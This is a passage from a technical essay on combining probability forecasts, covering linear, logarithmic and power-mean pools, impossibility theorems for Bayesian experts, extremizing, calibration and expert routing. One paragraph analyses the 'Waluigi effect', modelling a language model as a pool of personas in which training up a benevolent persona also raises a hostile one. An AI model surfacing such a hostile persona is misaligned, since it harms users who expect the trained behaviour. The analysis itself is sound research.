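By symmetry, each agent's welfare rises from −0.333 to −0.204 under the logarithmic pool and falls to −0.561 under the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives both second choices almost no probability, because each gets almost none from one of the agents. The construction uses one more outcome than there are agents. Copying these two agents and dividing each one's weight among its copies allows more agents with the same three outcomes, and changes neither the pool nor anyone's gain.

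Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no positive weights make every member better off. A and B are one such group. Each has a welfare of −0.779 under its own distribution. Their best joint outcome is y, but even certainty of y would give each only −1.139, so no distribution makes both better off.

### From prediction to preference

These results depend on treating an agent's predictions as its preferences, and Lee and colleagues give two reasons for this. Cross-entropy training maximizes log-probability, so they take log-probability to be the network's implicit utility. They also draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to bring them about. In their example, a hungry agent gives a higher probability to finding food.

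The argument from training confuses log loss with the welfare function. Log loss compares different forecasts for the same outcome, while the welfare function compares different outcomes under the same forecast. Training with log loss rewards a network for giving a high probability to the text that came next. Similarly, a meteorologist who wants a good score should give rain a high probability when rain is likely, but this gives her no reason to want rain. By her own beliefs, her own forecast has the highest expected log score, so she would never expect to gain by adopting a pool.

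The idea fits a language model better when the model writes text, because its distribution then determines what it does, but its probabilities still reflect habit as well as any preference. Developers often then train the model for high reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model. The best distribution under this penalty is proportional to the original distribution times the exponential of the scaled reward. Recovering the reward therefore requires dividing out the original distribution, much as Dietrich's formula for private evidence divides out the prior.

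Another construction in the same paper shows the importance of this step by letting beliefs and welfare differ. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and hopes for dry weather, while another gives dry weather 0.9 and hopes for rain. Both the linear and the logarithmic pool give each kind of weather 0.5. By the paper's general definition both forecasters benefit, since each now gives the weather they want a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, although pooling does not change the weather. Because the example has only two outcomes and one of the pools is linear, it shows that neither impossibility result holds when welfare can differ from belief.

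The gains from logarithmic pooling have another explanation if we accept the preference reading. An agent whose welfare is $\log p_i$ would do best by always choosing its favourite outcome, but it doesn't. In the table above, agent 1 could square its own distribution and rescale it, which would raise its welfare to −0.133. That is more than it gains by joining agent 2. The softmax distribution is the best choice only for an agent that also values the entropy of its choices. If we add $H(p)$ to the expected welfare, the total is

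$$\sum_o p(o) \log p_i(o) + H(p) = -\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i),$$

which is highest when $p = p_i$. By the standard that makes softmax choice rational, no agent ever gains by joining a pool.

Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to show a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. They model the network as a logarithmic pool of personas and show that, if a benevolent persona's weight increases while the pooled distribution stays close to the original, some opposing persona's weight must increase too. For example, suppose a benevolent persona favours x over z, a hostile one favours z over x by the same amount, and a neutral one is indifferent, and their weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the benevolent weight rises to 0.3 and the pool stays the same, the hostile weight must also rise to 0.3, and the neutral weight falls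 to 0.4.

This follows from the arithmetic of weighted sums and depends on the pool barely changing. Such training is usually meant to change the model's behaviour, and to the extent that the pool can move towards x, nothing has to cancel the benevolent persona. Lee and colleagues say that their personas are components of a probability model and need not correspond to any identifiable mechanism in a real network.

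### Geometric rationality

The word "geometric" suggests a link between the logarithmic pool and *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts by Garrabrant (2022). He uses the name for methods that tend to maximize a geometric expectation, the exponential of an expected logarithm. One of his examples is Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the agreement with the largest product of expected utilities, each measured from what that party would get without an agreement.

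For beliefs, his method gives the linear pool. In *The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality*, a post in the series, he imagines several hypotheses, each with a probability and a distribution over possible worlds. He recommends the belief $q$ that maximizes the geometric expectation of the probability $q$ gives to the true world. The linear pool does this, because maximizing that expectation is equivalent to maximizing $\sum_i w_i \sum_o p_i(o) \log q(o)$, and so to minimizing the average $\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q)$. Maximizing the ordinary expectation instead would put all belief on the single most probable world.

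The post lists "gerrymander resistance", which is marginalization in pooling terms, as a virtue of the geometric method. Splitting a world by adding details to it may change which world is most probable, but it does not change the recommended probabilities of the original events.

Unlike an ordinary average, the method also works when the hypotheses divide the possible worlds differently, but the results can be odd. Suppose one expert reports only that x has probability 0.6, and another reports only that z has probability 0.4. The best $q$ is (0.6, 0, 0.4), which agrees with both experts but rules out y, which neither did. When a reader raised a case like this, the reply was that any event a hypothesis distinguishes gets at least the hypothesis's weight times the probability it gives the event, so the zeros fall on events that no hypothesis distinguishes.

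Another reader wondered whether the logarithmic pool could be a bargain between hypotheses, each of which values an outcome by the probability it gives that outcome. This works if they must settle on a single outcome. For A and B, the geometric average of the two probabilities is 0.32 for y and 0.16 for each of x and z, so they choose y, which is also the most probable outcome under the logarithmic pool. But Nash bargaining also allows lotteries. An even chance of x or z gives each expert an expected value of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, compared with 0.32 for y, so both would prefer the lottery.

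*unpacking geometric rationality* describes such mixtures as crucial to the benefits of the approach. A product of expected utilities can be higher for a lottery than for any of the outcomes in it, which is impossible for an agent that maximizes expected utility. If A's favourite outcome has a utility of 4 for A and 0 for B, and B's favourite has the reverse, the product is 0 for either outcome and 4 for an even lottery between them. A weighted sum with equal weights is 2 for both outcomes and for the lottery. With unequal weights, it is highest for the favourite of whoever has more weight.

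### When beliefs and values both differ

An expert that chooses between actions usually has beliefs about what will happen and preferences over the possible results. A system can pool the experts' final choices, or it can pool their beliefs and preferences separately and then choose. The two methods can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a gamble depends on whether some event happens. Expert 1 gives the event a probability of 0.9 and gets a utility of 1 from the gamble if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Expert 2 gives the event a probability of 0.1 and has the opposite utilities. Each expects a utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from accepting the gamble and 0 from declining it.

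If the experts are softmax choosers, each accepts with probability $e^{0.8}/(1 + e^{0.8})$, or 0.69. Any rule that combines their choices and preserves unanimity, whether linear, logarithmic or top-one, also accepts with probability 0.69. If the system pools beliefs first, a linear or logarithmic pool gives the event a probability of 0.5. The average utility of the gamble is 0 whether or not the event happens, so the system values the gamble at 0. If taking part lowered each expert's utility by 0.1, the system would prefer to decline a gamble that both experts want.

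Averaging the experts' expected utilities directly respects their agreement and values the gamble at 0.8, but with fixed weights it lets a dealer exploit the system. The dealer charges each expert 0.5 to enter the gamble, and the system accepts. Before the gamble pays out, everyone learns whether the event happened. One expert now values the gamble at 1 and the other at −1, so the average is 0, and the system sells the gamble back for 0.1 each. Each expert has lost 0.4 whether or not the event happened.

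Changing the weights prevents the loss. Let $f(s)$ be the result of an action if the state of the world is $s$. The average expected utility can be written as

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_s p_i(s)\, u_i(f(s)) = \sum_s p_{\text{lin}}(s) \sum_i h_i(s)\, u_i(f(s)), \qquad h_i(s) = \frac{w_i\, p_i(s)}{p_{\text{lin}}(s)}.$$

Here $h_i(s)$ is the responsibility of expert $i$ for state $s$, as in the 1991 training rule. If the event happens, a Bayesian gate raises expert 1's weight to 0.9, and the gamble is still worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A gate that combines experts' choices with weighted utilities should therefore update its weights after an event to which the experts gave different probabilities, but keep them fixed when an option only becomes unavailable.

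Under this solution, expert 1's values get 90% of the weight in the system's decisions if the event happens and 10% if it doesn't. Expert 1 predicted better in the first case, but it isn't clear why that should make its values more important.

### The impossibility results

The system in this example has no single utility function, because it values the same result differently in different states. Economists usually require a rational agent to have one probability distribution over the states and one utility function for all of them. In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser showed that separate rules for combining beliefs and values lead to a dictatorship if the group must always respect unanimous preferences.

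Mongin extended such results in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. He imagines an insurer deciding which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit the experts' probabilities, so he can only ask them to rank the versions, and he wants a rational ranking of his own that respects their agreement. Given some technical assumptions, the weaker unanimity conditions make one expert a dictator. The strong condition requires the insurer to prefer one version to another if at least one expert does and no expert has the opposite preference. It can hold only if the experts have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

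The proof for two experts is short if the results of actions can include lotteries.

1. Respecting unanimity over actions forces the group's value for an action to be a weighted sum of the experts' expected utilities, with weights $a_1, a_2 \ge 0$, plus a constant. This is Harsanyi's reasoning again.
2. If the group also has one distribution $p$ and one utility function $u$, then in each state $s$, up to a constant,
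$$p(s)\,u = a_1\, p_1(s)\, u_1 + a_2\, p_2(s)\, u_2.$$
3. Adding this up over all states gives $u = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2$, again up to a constant.
4. Substituting this into step 2, $a_1\big(p(s) - p_1(s)\big)u_1 + a_2\big(p(s) - p_2(s)\big)u_2$ must be constant across results.
5. If the two utility functions are different enough that no weighted combination of them is constant, both coefficients must be zero. So $p = p_1$ if expert 1 has any weight, and $p = p_2$ if expert 2 does.

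Unless the experts share the same beliefs, only one of them can have any weight, and the group adopts that expert's beliefs and values. (The gamble's utilities are exact opposites, so they add up to a constant and fall outside step 5.)

Mongin considers whether utilities that depend on the state avoid the paradox. Such utilities are often reasonable, since money may be worth less to someone in a state where they die. If the theory places no limits on this dependence, the paradox disappears, as it did for the Bayesian gate. But then the agent's choices no longer determine its probabilities, because halving the probability of a state and doubling all the utilities in it changes no decision. Mongin therefore tries an intermediate theory that still determines the probabilities. The impossibility results hold again in this theory, but only for some states and under stronger assumptions.

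The same ambiguity affects any attempt to read preferences from a distribution. A system may give x a probability of 0.64 because it expects x, favours x, or both.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The most common reply to these results is that groups needn't respect every unanimous preference. Dietrich credits Mongin with the argument that a unanimity can be "spurious". For example, all the citizens of a state may want it to leave a union, some because they want it open to the world and expect independence to open it, and others because they want it isolated and expect independence to isolate it. At least one of the groups is badly mistaken about the consequences, so their agreement is only a weak reason to leave. The two experts' agreement about the gamble is spurious in the same way.

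One can object that overriding a choice everyone wants is paternalistic, especially if they bear the consequences themselves. This objection is weaker when the experts are components of a machine that acts for someone else.

Dietrich reports that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) restrict the requirement to actions whose results depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The group must then average both the utilities and the beliefs, so it pools each linearly. Dietrich shows that such a group still fails to update rationally. He adapts their story about two gentlemen considering a duel. The first would win in state 1, where he is stronger. The second would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has a better weapon. The first gentleman's utilities are 1 for winning and −5 for losing, and the second's are 1 and 0. Not dueling is worth 0 to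 both. They then learn that neither has a better weapon, which rules out state 3.

| | Probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 before | Value of a duel before | Probabilities after | Value of a duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Average utilities, linear pool | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
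| Average utilities, logarithmic pool | 0.51, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

Two groups, one pooling beliefs linearly and the other logarithmically, at first reject a duel that both gentlemen want. By Bayes' rule, the linear group's probabilities after the news should be 0.83 and 0.17, which makes a duel worth 0.08. But pooling the gentlemen's new beliefs linearly gives 0.72 and 0.28, so the group still rejects the duel. The logarithmic group gets the same probabilities whether it pools before or after the news, and it now accepts the duel.

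Dietrich proves that, except when there are exactly two states, the only rules that satisfy four requirements average the members' utilities linearly and their beliefs geometrically. The group must maximize expected utility, update by Bayes' rule on public information, depend continuously on its members' preferences, and be indifferent between two actions if all its members are indifferent between them and have identical beliefs. The weights for beliefs are nonnegative and sum to one, and they can differ from the weights for utilities. Both sets of weights may depend on the members' utilities but not on their beliefs. If there is only one state, there is no uncertainty, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem.

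The last requirement is deliberately weak, because people can also agree on a belief for conflicting reasons. In Dietrich's example, everyone thinks that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some think so because the government's advisers said it would and they trust the advisers, others because the advisers denied it and they distrust them. Similarly, A and B agree that y has a probability of 0.32 but disagree about the other two outcomes. This weakens the objection to the logarithmic pool raising the probability of y to 0.50.

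Dietrich conjectures that adding the stronger requirement of Gilboa and colleagues to his own would lead to dictatorship again. The group's beliefs would have to be both a geometric and a linear pool of its members' beliefs, which is possible only if one member's beliefs have all the weight. The group's values could still be an average of several members' values.

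## Which rule predicts best, and when

An incoherent pool can still forecast better than a coherent one, because accuracy depends on how the experts' probabilities relate to the truth, and the axioms constrain only how the pool's probabilities relate to one another.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose two sources give a claim probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.55 and the logarithmic pool 0.57, while the plain product gives 0.63. Tammet and colleagues derive the conditions under which each figure is the correct probability.

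Averaging is correct when only one of the reports applies, as with two equally likely readings of a question. The plain product is correct when both sources started from even odds and reported calibrated probabilities based on separate evidence. A source is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

The logarithmic pool is correct for two sources with separate evidence if both report twice the log-odds that their evidence justifies. It is also correct if both sources accurately report the same evidence, but then their reports are identical and the linear pool is correct too. The logarithmic pool can also combine whole distributions. Suppose one test run of a model finds 12 failures in 20 tasks, another finds 18 in 20, and each run produces a distribution over the model's failure rate, starting from a flat prior. The logarithmic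 pool of the two distributions matches the result of a single run with 15 failures in 20. The plain product matches a run with 30 in 40, which is right only if the two runs used different tasks. If the overlap between the tasks is unknown, the logarithmic pool avoids counting any of them twice.

Tammet and colleagues checked these conditions by simulating each mechanism at least 100,000 times. The observed frequencies matched the derived probabilities to within sampling error.

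### The cost of the wrong rule

They then measured how much each rule loses under the other mechanisms. In each of 100,000 rounds, a bettor pools two reports into a probability $q$, then stakes a fraction $q$ of their wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no" at even odds. This multiplies their wealth by $2q$ or $2(1-q)$. The average base-2 logarithm of this multiplier is the log score, up to a sign and a constant. This average is highest when the bettor stakes the true probability $p$, and staking $q$ instead lowers it by $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ bits per round.

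| How the reports arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Plain product | Ignoring the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings of a question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Separate evidence, calibrated reports | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Separate evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

A shortfall of 0.089 bits per round leaves the bettor, after 100 rounds, with about 1/478 of the wealth of someone who knew the true probabilities. A badly chosen rule can be worse than none: in the first row, the plain product does worse than always betting evenly. The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the three rules, 0.070 bits. This is only a modest reason to prefer it when nothing is known about the sources, because the three mechanisms aren't a representative sample of real problems.

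All three rules fail if the probabilities being pooled don't describe the same event. If 0.3 and 0.8 are the chances that two independent attempts at a task succeed, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.86. In this setting, each rule loses more than 0.2 bits per round.

The second measure of cost is based on decisions. A system can send an answer to a human reviewer at cost $c$, or release it and lose 1 if the answer is faulty, so it should ask for a review when the probability of a fault exceeds $c$. Suppose a review costs 0.6, and two sources with separate evidence put the probability of a fault at 0.3 and 0.8. The correct probability is 0.63, so the system should ask for a review, which it does with the plain product but not with either average. In the simulations with separate evidence, the two averages led to extra costs when a review cost 0.2 or 0.8. In one comparison, the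 avoidable cost per answer was 0.182, against a minimum of 0.165.

When a review costs exactly 0.5, the average, the plain product and the logarithmic pool always lead to the same decision. The plain product exceeds 1/2 when $p_1 p_2 > (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which simplifies to $p_1 + p_2 > 1$, the condition for the average to exceed 1/2. Taking square roots of both sides of the first inequality gives the condition for the logarithmic pool, which is therefore the same. A benchmark that counts only how often the pooled answer falls on the right side of 1/2 gives all three rules the same score, even though their log scores differ.

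This equivalence holds for two equally weighted reports on a yes-or-no question. With three reports of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.46, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.65 and the plain product 0.86. With three outcomes, the rules can disagree even when there are only two experts. For A and B, the linear pool ranks y last, while the logarithmic pool and the plain product rank it first.

The study covers only two sources and yes-or-no questions, and in every simulation the mechanism is known. Each rule predicts best in the setting built for it, so the simulations confirm the algebra and measure how much worse predictions get under the wrong rule, but they don't show which settings are common. In practice, the relationship between the sources has to be inferred from data, a problem Tammet and colleagues leave for future work.

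### The safe range of power means

Razafindralambo and colleagues ask which rules are safe whatever the mechanism. They study the family of power means, which Evans and Guo also use:

$$p_r(o) = \frac{M_r(o)}{Z_r}, \qquad M_r(o) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(o)^r\Big)^{1/r},$$

where $Z_r$ is the sum of $M_r(o)$ over all outcomes. Setting $r = 1$ gives the linear pool and the limit $r \to 0$ gives the logarithmic pool. As $r$ grows, the rule approaches taking the highest probability that any expert gives to each outcome and rescaling. As $r$ falls, it approaches taking the lowest.

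For every $r$ between 0 and 1, the pool's log loss never exceeds the experts' average log loss, whichever outcome occurs. This extends a guarantee shared by the linear and logarithmic pools. The proof uses the fact that $M_r$ never decreases as $r$ rises.

1. If $r \ge 0$, then $M_r(o)$ is at least the geometric mean $M_0(o)$, and the logarithm of the geometric mean is the experts' average log-probability.
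2. If $r \le 1$, then $M_r(o)$ is at most the arithmetic mean $M_1(o)$. The arithmetic means sum to one over the outcomes, so $Z_r \le 1$, and dividing by $Z_r$ can only raise the probability of the outcome that occurs.

For every $r$ outside this range, there are two experts and an outcome for which the pool does worse than the experts' average. Experts A and B provide examples on both sides of the range. Bold figures in the table are losses above the experts' average.

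| $r$ | Pooled x, y, z | Log loss if x or z occurs | Log loss if y occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ (lowest) | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | **2.303** | 0.223 |
| −1 | 0.16, 0.68, 0.16 | 1.833 | 0.386 |
| 0 (logarithmic) | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 1/2 | 0.305, 0.390, 0.305 | 1.188 | 0.941 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 1.079 | 1.139 |
| 2 | 0.370, 0.261, 0.370 | 0.995 | **1.344** |
| $\infty$ (highest) | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.916 | **1.609** |
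| *Experts' average* | | *1.833* | *1.139* |

When $r > 1$, the rule fails on outcomes that the experts agree about. A and B both give y a probability of 0.32, so $M_r(y)$ is 0.32 for every $r$. But the pooled values for x and z rise with $r$, so $Z_r$ exceeds one and rescaling pushes y below 0.32. In one of the paper's examples, two classifiers both give the correct label 0.9 and disagree only about how to divide the remaining 0.1. Taking the highest probability for each label and rescaling lowers the correct label to 0.865.

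When $r < 0$, the rule fails on outcomes that the experts strongly disagree about. If one expert's probability for an outcome shrinks towards zero, the geometric mean shrinks only as fast as the square root of that probability, while a power mean with negative $r$ shrinks in proportion to it. With A and B, the loss doesn't reach the experts' average until $r$ falls to $-1$, and only a more extreme pair would make the rule fail at an $r$ closer to 0.

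The guarantee depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.5, and it doesn't happen. Their logarithmic pool is 0.99. The pool's Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.98, which is worse than the forecasters' average of 0.62. The linear pool keeps its guarantee under the Brier score because squaring is convex.

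### Ten copies of a network

Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the family on deep ensembles, whose networks share an architecture but start from different random values and see the training data in different orders. They built five ensembles of ten networks for each of three data sets. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. DermaMNIST has images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes, and about two thirds of the lesions are benign moles. IMDb has 50,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

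On all three datasets, every rule with $r$ between 0 and 1 had a lower log loss than the individual networks. Taking the lowest probabilities did worse than a single network, and on DermaMNIST taking the highest did about as well as one.

The best value of $r$ was between 0.3 and 0.5 on DermaMNIST, between 0.6 and 1 on IMDb, and between 1.2 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, which is outside the guaranteed range. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool was consistently better. The linear pool did relatively badly on DermaMNIST, where some classes make up only 1–5% of the images. The paper connects this with a 2023 study by Buchanan and colleagues, which also found that logarithmic pooling did better on data sets with many rare classes.

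The failure above 1 was hard to see in these ensembles, because independently trained networks rarely agree closely on one class while differing on the others. The researchers therefore produced it by copying one trained CIFAR-100 network and adding random noise to every logit except that of the correct class. Taking the highest probabilities was then the worst rule.

Deep ensembles are a narrow test of pooling rules because their networks share the same training data and architecture, and so differ mainly by chance. The designer of a mixture wants the experts to learn different things.

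### Averages of calibrated forecasts

When the experts know different things, a linear pool with fixed weights has a systematic error. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) show in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

A short argument shows why. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let $q = \sum_i w_i p_i$ be the pool. An expert who is calibrated satisfies $\mathbb{E}[Y p_i] = \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$, so

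$$\mathbb{E}[Yq] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}[p_i^2] = \mathbb{E}[q^2] + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - q)^2\big]}_{D}.$$

A calibrated pool would satisfy $\mathbb{E}[Yq] = \mathbb{E}[q^2]$. The extra term $D$ is the experts' expected disagreement, which is positive unless they always give the same forecast. The pool is therefore underconfident, meaning that events happen more often than it predicts when its probability is high and less often when it is low.

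For example, suppose an event has a prior probability of 1/2, and two forecasters each see a separate signal that is right 80% of the time. Each gives a calibrated forecast of 0.8 or 0.2. When both forecast 0.8, the linear pool also gives 0.8, but the event happens 94% of the time. The pool's expected Brier score, calculated from its own probabilities, is 0.189, while its actual score averages 0.131. The difference of 0.058 equals $2D$. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that underconfidence equals twice the expected disagreement for a wider class of scores.

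This is consistent with the simulation in which the linear pool was exactly right, because the sources there are calibrated only for their own reading of the question. If the other reading applies half the time and its probability averages 0.5, the event happens in only 65% of the cases where a source gives it a probability of 0.8. The sources are therefore overconfident about the whole question, and averaging corrects this.

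The theorem also assumes fixed weights. Suppose each of two experts is informed about a different half of the inputs and gives the overall base rate on the other half. Both are calibrated, but a fixed average always pulls the informed expert's forecast toward the base rate. A gate that selects the informed expert for each input returns a calibrated forecast.

The linear pool's caution is useful because forecasts are often overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites work by Hora showing, in theory and on data, that linear pooling can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts when these tend to be overconfident. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan show that linear pooling tends to spread probability more widely, and they think this helps explain its success with forecasts that are too narrow. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues,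 the linear pool also lost less with overconfident sources, 0.015 bits per round when they doubled their log-odds compared with 0.089 when they were calibrated.

The two errors cancel only by luck, because the pool's extra caution depends on how much the experts disagree rather than on how overconfident they are. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* finds that underconfidence grows with the diversity of the crowd and proposes leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting instead keep the average and adjust it with a curve based on the beta distribution and fitted to past outcomes. In the example with two signals, the ideal curve would change 0.8 to 0.94 and 0.2 to 0.06, and leave 0.5 unchanged.

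The theorem and both remedies need care in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan remark that real forecasts are rarely ideal, so a rule that could never be exactly right for ideal forecasters may still be the most useful.

### Sharpening the average

A simpler correction is to average the log-odds and multiply the result by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{pooled log-odds} = \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

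Forecasters call this extremizing when $\gamma$ is greater than one. The logarithmic pool has $\gamma = 1$ and the product of $n$ experts has $\gamma = n$, so values in between give pools sharper than the first and less sharp than the second. Tammet and colleagues searched for the best factor for two sources under several mechanisms.

| Reports | Best $\gamma$ | Remaining loss, bits per round |
|---|---|---|
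| Same evidence | 1 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, log-odds doubled | 1 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, calibrated | 2 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, log-odds halved | 4 | 0 |
| One shared and one private observation each | 1.2 | 0.044 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. No single factor is right in that case, because the correct adjustment depends on the sources' evidence in that round. Sources that distort their reports differently also need separate weights. When one source doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, weights of 1/2 and 2 gave the best possible growth rate, 0.380 bits per round, while the best common weight gave 0.280.

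Evidence from human forecasters favours some sharpening. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies, by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues, in which a sharpening factor above one improved scores in forecasting tournaments. This fits the theory if the participants held partly separate information. The best factor for one group may not suit another, because it depends on how much information the members share and how confident they are.

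Sharpening also moves every forecast away from 1/2 without dividing out the prior. If an event has a prior probability of 10% and two people with separate evidence both now say 20%, Dietrich's formula gives 36%, but sharpening with $\gamma = 2$ gives 6%. Sharpening can therefore look worse in a tournament whose questions have base rates far from 1/2 than it would with the prior divided out. In the simulations with a prior of 0.3, the plain product did 0.056 bits per round worse because it didn't divide out the prior.

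*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs a forecasting system based on one language model five times on each question. The runs sometimes differ considerably because they make different web searches. Averaging their logits did not consistently beat averaging their probabilities. The paper still prefers logits on one benchmark, partly because that method handles failed runs better, and calls the choice empirical. Since the five runs share a model and have much in common, the theory gives little reason to expect a large gain from multiplying their odds.

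### Comparisons between trained models

Comparisons on trained models show how much the result depends on the way the experts were made. Ajirak, Waxman and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion of Gaussian Processes Predictions with Monte Carlo Sampling*, combined Gaussian processes, models that give a bell-shaped distribution for a numerical outcome at each input. The linear pool of several such curves can have several peaks. Their logarithmic pool is a single bell curve with precision (one divided by the variance)

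$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Ajirak and colleagues let the weights depend on the input and, for the product, didn't require them to sum to one. The pooled curve can therefore be narrower or wider than any expert's.

The experiment tested both rules under joint training and stacking. Joint training learns the experts and the weights together, as in a mixture of experts. Stacking trains the experts first and then fits only the weights. The data were 1,000 artificial points drawn from a mixture of three experts, with 800 for training and 200 for testing, and the score was the average log loss over five random splits.

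With joint training, the mixture and the product predicted about equally well with two experts, but the mixture became better as the number of experts grew to five. With stacking, the product predicted better for every number of experts tested. Joint training gave better predictions than stacking under both rules.

The first result is unsurprising, because the data came from a mixture and joint training could recover its structure. The second result came from stacking, where each expert was trained on its own random share of the data and so became a rough model of the whole problem, not a specialist in one part. Such experts hold separate evidence about the same function, which favours multiplying. Ajirak and colleagues instead credit the product's success to its free weights, which can adjust the variance to any size, but their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also used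 only one kind of artificial data with a single input variable, so it is weak evidence about large systems.

Separate evidence may also explain a result in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combines classifiers that each handle one type of input. Averaging the logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, averaging the raw probabilities gave the lowest, and averaging probabilities after calibrating each type of network fell in between. Some of the linear pool's disadvantage therefore came from networks whose confidence was on the wrong scale. The logarithmic pool and the plain product always pick the same label, so the accuracy results can't distinguish them.

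For text generation, the differences are smaller. In the word-sorting test by Chan and colleagues, the logarithmic pool beat the linear pool by only 0.2 points token by token and 1.2 points with ten particles. The confidence intervals are too wide for these differences to settle which pool is better.

### Pooling or selecting

Using one expert's forecast discards the information in the others' forecasts, but a router selects an expert separately for each input, so it can predict better than any single expert used for every input.

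If exactly one expert is right for each input and the gate's weights are each expert's true probability of being right, the linear pool is the correct forecast, and using expert $k$ alone adds an expected log loss of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{lin}} \,\|\, p_k)$. For A and B, the table shows this added loss when the router picks A.

| Weight on A | Linear pool for x, y, z | Extra log loss from using A alone |
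|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.340, 0.320, 0.340 | 0.513 |
| 0.70 | 0.460, 0.320, 0.220 | 0.223 |
| 0.95 | 0.610, 0.320, 0.070 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.634, 0.320, 0.046 | 0.0005 |

When one expert has nearly all the weight, as Nowlan and Hinton found after training, selecting that expert makes predictions almost no worse and saves the work of running the others. When the weights are less extreme, selecting can make predictions worse without lowering accuracy. With any weight on A above 1/2, the linear pool and the router both choose x, so they are right equally often, but the router is far too confident when the weight is 0.7.

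The router can also beat the linear pool when the gate's weights are wrong. Suppose A is always right on some group of inputs, but the gate gives A only slightly more than half of the weight there. The router uses A and has no extra log loss, while the linear pool has about 0.32. The router needs the gate only to rank the experts correctly, whereas the linear pool also needs accurate weights. Selecting one expert is therefore most attractive when the experts are specialists and the gate can identify the right one but its weights are poorly calibrated.
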